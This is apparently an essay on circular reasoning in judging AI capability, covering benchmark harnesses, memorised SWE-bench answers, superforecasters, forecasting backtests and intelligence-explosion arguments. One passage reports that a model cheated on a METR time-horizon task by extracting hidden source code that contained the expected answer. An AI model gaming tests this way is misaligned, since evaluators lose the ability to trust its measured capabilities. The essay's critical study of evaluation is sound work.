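The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The harness supplied no moves; it gave the model back its own earlier thinking. Memory of this kind isn't enough by itself to match Astra's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two kinds of help raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, still far below Astra.

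Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, but the comparison was unsound because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the comparison without mentioning this difference.

In programming tests, the most common cause of a high score other than capability is memory of the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The problems and the human programmers' fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three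 could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, in at least some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an older model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. A good programmer would probably fail such a test, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass it, so a pass is better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes.

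OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

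Sometimes the rival cause is cheating. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same harness. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

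| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Which row is right depends on the capability in question. If the claim is that Sol can find weaknesses in a computer system, the cheating is a real success. If the claim is that Sol can write software, a stolen answer doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Harding and Sharadin would discard these attempts, because the model wasn't trying to do the task as set. But they also warn that a result becomes less reliable the more data evaluators throw out, and here METR was left with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

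METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC benchmark, argued in 2019 that a system's success at a task may not come from intelligence, even when no one has cheated. If developers know the task in advance, they can bring a system to almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge by hand. The score then reflects how much they supplied. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and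 the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

ARC-AGI-3 applies part of this idea by counting actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it learns quickly once a game begins. But the count starts with the first action, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which is where a developer would build in skill. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage from training by inventing games that require only very basic knowledge.

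### Change the supposed cause and hold the rest fixed

Once someone has thought of a rival cause, an experiment can often separate its effect from that of the capability. Semmelweis, for example, changed the students' hand-washing while keeping the hospital the same. For AI models, the simplest such experiment is to compare two models in the same harness, then test a single model in different harnesses.

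In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing the model added about 55 points. Measuring the effect of the harness takes more care, because the headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize published scores for every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
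|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal for Astra in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, so a study that used only one harness would reach a conclusion that didn't hold in the other. An experiment with everything else fixed measures a cause's effect under those conditions, and the effect may be quite different in others.

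In the Provider Adapter harness, part of the reason is that scores near 100% have little room to rise. The same ceiling can hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher figure is the vendor's own. If it is accurate, we can't use a perfect score in a good enough harness to determine whether Astra or Opus 5 is the better player.

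Running every model in the same harness may also be unfair. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another, just as giving two generals cavalry would favour the one who had trained with horses. They would look for the conditions in which each model does best. To exclude prompts that reveal the answer, they would count only conditions in which the model is trying to do the task.

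OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. That is reasonable for measuring what customers will get, though the company gains from the higher scores. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which compares models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter, which shows what each model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

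### Say beforehand what failure would show

If passing a test would make us more confident in a model, failing it has to make us less confident. Suppose we think a model has a 50% chance of having some capability. A model that has it would pass the test 90% of the time, and a model that lacks it would pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise our confidence to 75% and a failure should lower it to 12.5%. We expect a pass 60% of the time, so our expected confidence after the test is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, the same as before the test.

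An enthusiast and a sceptic can each break this rule:

| Who is judging | After a pass | After a failure | Average expected before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts both results | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |
| An enthusiast who excuses failures | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| A sceptic who excuses passes | 50% | 12.5% | 35% |

Before the model answers any questions, the enthusiast can already expect to become more confident in its capability and the sceptic less confident, so neither needs the test.

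People can protect general beliefs in the same way. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings success may say of any system that fails that it was not truly intelligent, so no failure can count against the belief. Someone who thinks that machines have no intelligence may likewise dismiss any achievement by saying that it took no intelligence because a machine did it. This second habit is common enough to have a name, the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, which, taken literally, is a circular definition of the same kind as "genius is whatever wins battles".

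It is sometimes correct to reply that a person who failed wasn't intelligent, or that a task done successfully didn't require intelligence. A general who keeps losing evenly matched battles probably isn't a genius. Long multiplication once seemed a mark of a good mind, but the pocket calculator showed that a simple procedure is enough. The calculator argument is reasonable because anyone can inspect the procedure, and the same conclusion applies to a clerk who follows it on paper. A sceptic who says that a proof took no intelligence because a computer found it, but admires a mathematician who finds the same proof by the same steps, is only applying a rule that machines don't count.

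The same standard applies to excuses. When Sol did badly at ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI blamed the harness, as a developer might after any poor score. OpenAI then tested this explanation by changing two settings and running the games again. The score could have stayed the same, but it rose to 38.3%, which showed that the harness had been part of the problem. Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

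Harding and Sharadin's definition makes any failure even easier to excuse, since a developer can say the model wasn't trying. They therefore ask evaluators to register, before looking at the results, how they will tell whether the model was trying.

ARC Prize has a mixed record by this standard. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI models to keep needing more actions than people, and when Astra needed fewer, it reported that it had been wrong. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so declining to call Astra AGI was consistent with what it had already said. But the series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, and the foundation plans new benchmarks as models master the old ones. Unless the foundation lists the results that would close the gap, a critic could fairly suspect that there will always be another benchmark.

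Nobody can foresee every way a test may go wrong, so an excuse made after a failure sometimes identifies a real flaw in the test. The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's tests, for example, didn't know the tests would reject good solutions. But a search for flaws can be one-sided. OpenAI chose its 138 problems from those that a model had often failed, so that part of its audit was likely to find undeserved failures but had little chance of finding undeserved passes. Its separate search for memorised answers partly corrected this.

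## How does the circle enter forecasting?

Nobody can adjust a forecast to fit a result that doesn't exist yet, so a good forecast ought to be better evidence of ability than a high score on a benchmark whose answers are on the internet. But people still reason in circles about both forecasters and the things they forecast. For example, when an economist correctly predicts a crash, journalists say she foresaw it because she is unusually perceptive, although the correct prediction is their only evidence that she is. Someone might also define a future technology by its effects and then predict that it will have them.

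### Picked on one year, tested on the next

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran four annual forecasting tournaments for university teams. The Good Judgment Project won all four. Its thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities for more than 500 events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. It runs from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a 75% chance to one of two outcomes, which then happens. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A forecaster who always answered 50% to such questions would score 0.5.

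At the end of each year the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams for the following year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) explains that those who had merely been lucky should then fall back towards the average, like the coin-tossers on their retest, while the skilled should stay ahead.

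*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that there was some regression but that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If luck alone decided who came in the top 2%, only about 2% of them would have done so.

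The second-year scores are held-out outcomes, but between the two years the project had also moved its best people into elite teams. Members of those teams shared news and questioned each other more than other volunteers did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. In the project's own randomised comparisons, people had forecast better in teams than alone. Some of the superforecasters' lasting success may therefore have come from their teammates.

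Luck probably doesn't explain most of the superforecasters' success. Their elite teams beat the project's ordinary teams, which wouldn't be expected if the members were average forecasters who had been lucky for a year. But being called superforecasters might have made them work harder. To separate the effect of the title from that of ability, the project could have randomly left half of them in ordinary teams without the title.

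Better forecasters also did better on intelligence tests and knew more about politics, which is evidence from outside the tournament of the kind Yvain wanted for General Lee. Among behaviours, how often people updated their forecasts best predicted their accuracy. Since the tournament averaged each person's score over the days a question was open, people who checked the news and promptly revised old forecasts gained an advantage over those who didn't. So the "skill" in a superforecaster's record includes a good deal of diligence.

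### Famous for one forecast

The economist who foresaw the crash has no such record. Her admirers noticed her because of one forecast. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. This is because forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme predictions, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

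Suppose there are 100 economists, 90 careful and 10 reckless. In a year when a crash is coming, a careful economist has a 20% chance of predicting it. In other years she has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. A reckless economist predicts a crash every other year, whatever the evidence. Then a crash happens:

| | Predicted the crash | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful economists | 18 | 72 |
| Reckless economists | 5 | 5 |
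| Share who are reckless | 22% | 6% |

An economist who predicted the crash is more than three times as likely to be reckless as one who missed it. A careful economist had a 20% chance of predicting it and a reckless one had a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio for careful against reckless is 0.4, and a correct prediction is evidence of recklessness. That evidence isn't decisive, because most of the economists who predicted the crash are careful.

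Denrell and Fang drew their evidence from two laboratory experiments and from forecasts that professionals had given to the *Wall Street Journal*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the forecasts were for interest rates and inflation. The people closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate overall. Those whose unusual predictions had come true once or twice got a reputation as sages, though they were wrong more often than not.

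This doesn't conflict with the Good Judgment Project's finding. The project scored every forecast its volunteers made, whereas a reputation for having foreseen a crash leaves out the predicted crashes that never came. Over twenty years with one crash, a reckless economist would raise about nine or ten false alarms and a careful one probably none, so anyone with their full records could soon tell them apart.

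The conventional forecasters were not necessarily the perceptive ones. Anyone can be close to conventional opinion by reading the other forecasts and copying the average, which is often accurate because individual errors partly cancel. A forecaster who does this can score well by relying on the crowd's judgment, without being perceptive.

### Testing a machine on the past

Copying is also one of several problems in tests of AI forecasters. A question about next year takes a year to score, and by then the model may be out of date. Researchers therefore tend to run backtests, in which they pick a past date, try to keep all later information from the model, and ask it about events that have since happened.

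A model may forecast an outcome correctly because it memorized that outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering* (2026) considers models that read central-bank statements for economic forecasters. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 may be able to predict the rise in inflation that followed a 2021 Federal Reserve statement without inferring it from the statement. One check is to compare versions of the same model whose training data stop at different dates, and see whether each does better on outcomes that its training data could have included. Economic history provides few cases for this check, and outcomes within any one year vary too little to show whether a model has memorized individual quarters.

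A backtest can reveal the answer even to a model with no knowledge of the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet know whether you were right. Similarly, suppose a tester in 2025 picks only questions whose answers are already known, including whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The answer must be no, because a yes couldn't be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without real forecasting for reasons like these.

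Search engines also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One result was misdated, but another was apparently an old article about the Electoral College, which nobody at the time would have thought relevant to the search. Removing misdated pages would not fix this second kind of leak, because later events have changed how the search engine ranks old pages.

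Testers also cannot rely on the knowledge cutoff that a developer states for a model. OpenAI gave October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this might have been a good guess, since in October newspapers had already discussed a visit.

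A live tournament avoids all these leaks, because no training set or search engine can contain an outcome that hasn't happened. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard. But a model can still copy people. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. A model that looks up the price and repeats it will match the human crowd exactly. Paleka and colleagues rightly call this comparison circular, since the crowd's forecast is both the standard and the model's answer. They suggest showing the model the price and scoring only how much the model improves on it.

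Even without copying, a model can win a single tournament by gambling. Imagine twenty questions that all depend on who wins an evenly matched election. A model that answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.5 whoever wins. A model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 2. Its average is 1, much worse than 0.5. But if several models gamble and they don't all back the same candidate, one of them will top the table. As with the economist's crash, the success comes from one piece of luck, even though it produces twenty correct answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election decides the result.

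They say that the scores are hard to trust, but they don't claim to have shown that AI models forecast badly, and they say they have no proof that fixing the tests would lower the scores. More recent work has not solved the problem. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a model may remember outcomes even when testers restrict it to information from before the event, and that there are no large audits of whether models have seen the standard datasets they supposedly never saw. It also warns that a test with strict date controls may still not resemble the decisions people want forecasts for.

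### Scoring a thin record

Superforecasters answered hundreds of questions that had clear answers. People who forecast the future of AI usually make a few large, often vague claims, some of which can't be checked for decades.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined several cases and found that the signs of a reliable forecaster could be misleading. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had the best credentials available, and their plan was detailed and sensible, but the problems proved far harder than they expected. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, compared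 AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism of the day would fade. He was right about that and about how much trouble computers would have with ambiguous language, but wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit.

Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reasons not to trust Dreyfus, and that most outsiders who contradict a whole field are mistaken. If we remember Dreyfus and forget the outsiders who were wrong, we infer his skill from his success, as with the economist who called the crash.

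Even when a forecaster makes many predictions, the score depends on who judges them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, with some leniency about the date. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and 11% impossible to classify. In assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108.

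Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. That judgement depends on how likely the predictions looked in 1999, which is very hard for people to assess when they already know what happened. A forecaster who predicts ten near-certainties will score better than one who predicts ten long shots, but may know much less.

The dispute over Yudkowsky's record presents the same difficulty, with even less evidence. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, and many people give his estimate extra weight because he worked on the problem before almost anyone else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* introduced LessWrong readers to an essay about the negative side of his record. The essay's writer argued that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky had made a dramatic, overconfident prediction about technology,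 including an early one about the dangers of nanotechnology. The writer called the examples cherry-picked, and a LessWrong reader asked why anyone would publish a selection they knew to be misleading.

If someone makes twenty predictions with 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, about two will still fail. A critic who cites only those two failures tells us as little about the forecaster's judgment as an admirer who cites two of the eighteen successes. We need all twenty predictions and the confidence behind each, but for a thinker who has spent decades writing essays, nobody has agreed on which predictions to count.

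One defender replied that anyone who says something new and important will end up with a mixed record, and that people with no embarrassing predictions often have none because they never made a large claim. The critic answered that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. Both can be right, since having original ideas and judging probabilities are different abilities. Yudkowsky's early work on AI risk is good evidence that he has original ideas. But his record with probabilities is what matters when the question is whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 99%, and that record is thin. His most important forecast can't improve it, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it came true.

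### True by definition

In forecasts about advanced AI, the name of the thing forecast can cause as much trouble as the word "skilled". The term "transformative AI" usually means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By that definition, "transformative AI will transform the economy" can't be false, for the same reason that a dormitive virtue can't fail to cause sleep. Someone who forecasts transformative AI by 2040 is still making a real claim, but only about the date and the probability.

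A definition by effect describes what governments and investors care about, and it doesn't require anybody to guess which abilities will matter. But people can apply it only after the effects have occurred, so nobody could tell whether a new system was transformative on the day of its release.

Other definitions refer to what a system can do. The oldest well-known example is Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing also forecast how well machines would do at it by 2000. Such a definition lets people check a system before it has affected anything. But it leaves out whether the ability matters, and a machine might pass by a trick the test's author hadn't thought of.

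The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, has used a third kind of definition. It asks its panel whether and when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Leaving the decision to a vote avoids arguments about whether a particular test was fair. However, the forecast is then partly about the panel itself, whose members might agree too early because a new system has impressed everyone, or too late because they keep raising their standards as machines improve.

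The choice matters in practice. Suppose that in 2035 a company releases a system that does every desk job better than nine out of ten professionals. The system is expensive to run, the law requires a human signature on most of its work, and five years later the economy is growing at its usual rate.

| What "AGI" means | Has it arrived? | True by definition | Still an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
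| AI that transforms the economy | No | AGI transforms the economy | Whether a system that can do every desk job will ever count as AGI |
| AI that does every desk job better than most professionals | Yes | AGI can do desk jobs | Whether AGI will transform the economy |
| AI that most of a panel calls AGI | It depends on the vote | Most of the panel calls it AGI | Whether AGI can do the jobs, and whether it will transform the economy |

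Although the machine is the same in both rows, "AGI will transform the economy" is therefore true by definition in the first row and a prediction that could be false in the second. The evidence from those five years is against the prediction.

A writer can easily slip from one row to another in the middle of an argument. Suppose a forecaster studies trends in test scores and gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every desk job by 2040. If it can, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the economy will have been transformed by then. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A reader who calls both events "AGI" will report a 50% chance of economic transformation, leaving out the uncertain step between them. Bruiger objected to the same kind of slip between the two meanings of "intelligence".

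### What a correct forecast confirms

A forecaster can avoid both circles by having a good record and a clear definition, and still be right for the wrong reason. Kurzweil based many of his predictions on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years, and on similar trends in computing. He also proposed a broader explanation, the Law of Accelerating Returns, which was supposed to cover the evolution of both life and technology.

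Kurzweil's successful predictions fit his general law and the more modest trends in computing equally well, since both imply that computers will keep improving quickly. To choose between them, Armstrong and colleagues considered how history could have gone differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, which is hard to reconcile with a law that fixes its pace. The trends in computing would be much harder to disrupt, at least while technological civilisation lasted. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's record supported his projections of computer technology, and they dismissed the general law as a literary device.

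*AI 2027* raises the same question about a newer forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and by the end of 2027 they far surpass people. Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

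Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions is a reason to be wary when forecasters grade themselves, but this grade is less suspicious than his because it put progress behind the scenario's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. If the grade is accurate, it supports people who expected rapid progress in 2025 over those who expected AI to stall.

Accurate predictions for 2025 are only weak evidence for the mechanism in *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research. Most of the acceleration it forecasts comes after 2025, once AI is doing a large share of the research. Someone who expected AI to contribute almost nothing to research, and progress to come from more chips, money and staff, could have made much the same predictions for 2025. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore about 1, however accurate those predictions were.

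The slower pace doesn't refute the mechanism either, because the feedback might be weaker or start later than in the scenario. That excuse is reasonable once, but not after every shortfall. A useful prediction would distinguish the two accounts, for instance that progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the research even if spending on chips and staff stays the same.

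## Do arguments for an intelligence explosion assume what they conclude?

The feedback loop in *AI 2027* is much older than the scenario. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described it in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He thought that once somebody built a clever enough machine, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". How much of that certainty comes from evidence, and how much from the way he defined the machine?

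### Good's argument in steps

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 3 follows from it if we accept step 2. Suppose someone builds a machine that proves better theorems and writes better novels than anybody alive but is a mediocre engineer. That machine wouldn't refute step 3, because it isn't ultraintelligent by Good's definition. It's fine to define a word this way, but we can't learn from the definition whether anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine.

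Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that such a machine, A, can design a better one. It would if A could design a better machine than its builders could together, because A is a machine they designed. But Good compared A with individual people, and nobody designs an advanced AI alone. A could outdo every engineer one at a time and still fall short of the thousands who worked together to build it. Even if A does design a better machine, B, the definition doesn't specify how much better B is, or whether B is a better designer than A.

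So no definition can establish whether an ultraintelligent machine is possible or whether each improvement would lead to another of similar size.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences applied Good's argument to teaching. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people expect one, although the steps are the same as Good's. The argument may fail because we don't know how to train a superteacher, or because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

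### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already restated Good's argument to show which parts were definitions. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued that, absent "defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

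Chalmers defined defeaters as things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He was careful not to define a defeater as anything that would prevent the explosion. If he had, his conclusion would have been that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it, which is true of every event.

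His case for the last step relies on a chain of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the one that created it. He calls two of the claims behind this chain definitional. The third, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is the substantive claim that any system more intelligent than another is also better at designing intelligent systems, by at least the same proportion.

The thesis could easily be false. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th machine in the chain will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started it. Chalmers also considers the possibility that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point.

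He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability, G, that helps its owner create systems with more of G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be skill at programming and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) concludes that the debate over whether general intelligence exists is a distraction here. His restatement is XiXiDu's deletion exercise on a larger scale, and the argument passes it. The argument still depends on two claims about the world, that G amplifies itself and that H rises with G.

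Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis, and his main example was Turing. He thought a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person had enabled Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

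Thorstad's last objection is that Turing may have been far better at design than an average person, and that his designs are good evidence that he was. This is the same problem as with the general and his battles. If we judge Turing's ability by the computer, we can't then cite the computer to show that a small advantage in ability has enormous results. We would need some other measure of how large his advantage was.

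### A theory of betterness

Hanson thought the word "intelligence" was so broad that it hid how much Good's successors were assuming. In *The Betterness Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness". She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits, as well as the theory itself. After a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she can take over the world.

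The story is silly because there is probably no such theory to discover. "Better" describes what people want, and what makes a joke better has little in common with what makes an army better. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all except by removing something that was holding them all back, as when a drug wears off.

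A commenter on Overcoming Bias answered that the comparison was unfair. No mechanism could make both a cup of tea and a planet better, but one mechanism might well support many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and improving it would then improve them all. Another reader doubted that anyone needed a theory. Someone with a brain-like program could add some simulated neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did. A third worried that a machine couldn't recognise a successor more intelligent than itself. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because even a weak chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by making them play each other.

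Kaj Sotala tried to identify a possible common mechanism in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He used research on human experts to pick out two things they do well, recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next, and asked how far a machine could improve on people at each. This partly defines "intelligence" independently of success, because a psychologist can test how many moves ahead a player sees without knowing who won. But expertise research also somewhat supports Hanson, since a chess master's store of patterns is of little use in medicine.

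The commenters' case looks stronger now than when Hanson wrote. Developers who train a larger language model on more data usually find that it improves at translation, law and programming together, which is roughly what we would expect if these abilities shared a common mechanism. Hanson was wrong to think that broad improvements were so rare. However, this way of producing them is slow and expensive, and broad improvements that each cost ten times as much as the last would not produce an explosion.

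### Returns that history could refute

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much improvement a given effort produces, which he called the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI might use its abilities to get more computing power or better algorithms, and these would increase its abilities. The question is whether it would get back more than it put in.

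He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that split an atom released more neutrons, which split more atoms. When each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off. When the average reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky used the reactor only to show that a feedback loop can die out, grow steadily or run away, depending on a number that nobody can work out just from knowing that the loop exists.

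He described three positions on that number for AI:

- In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- In the "combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth speeds up, but no single AI matters much.
- In the "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories, and quickly leaves everybody behind.

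Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumptions as a curve and say which curves the historical record rules out. For instance, he noted that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. That is evidence against the most pessimistic curves, on which every step takes ten times the work of the last. He admitted that the example was "incredibly oversimplified", and it doesn't rule out milder curves on which returns still diminish.

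He also warned against settling the question with a definition. If early scientists ask why fire is hot, it is presumptuous to begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance people once thought burning things gave off, because that builds a theory into the question. Critics of the explosion can make this mistake too. One of them defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program and proved that this complexity can grow only very slowly. But an AI could invent powerful technologies without improving itself in that sense, so the proof doesn't show whether an explosion is possible.

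*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 debate in which Hanson brought up a historical case of self-improving tools. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it didn't become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, not just on a few big ones.

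Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. It is true that the mouse did not improve its users' brains. But if he can call a loop too weak whenever it fails to explode, no failure can count as evidence against his argument. He would have to say beforehand how strong a loop must be to explode.

### When does self-improvement explode?

A simple equation can make that demand precise. Let I be the intelligence of an AI that is improving itself:

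$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

The left side is the speed at which I is rising. The constant c sets the overall pace, and k determines how strongly the speed depends on the level already reached. Suppose that I starts at 1 and that c is 0.1, so that in every case intelligence begins by growing at 10% a year. The solutions for three values of k are:

$$k=\tfrac{1}{2}:\ I=(1+0.05t)^2 \qquad k=1:\ I=e^{0.1t} \qquad k=2:\ I=\frac{1}{1-0.1t}$$

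| Years | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
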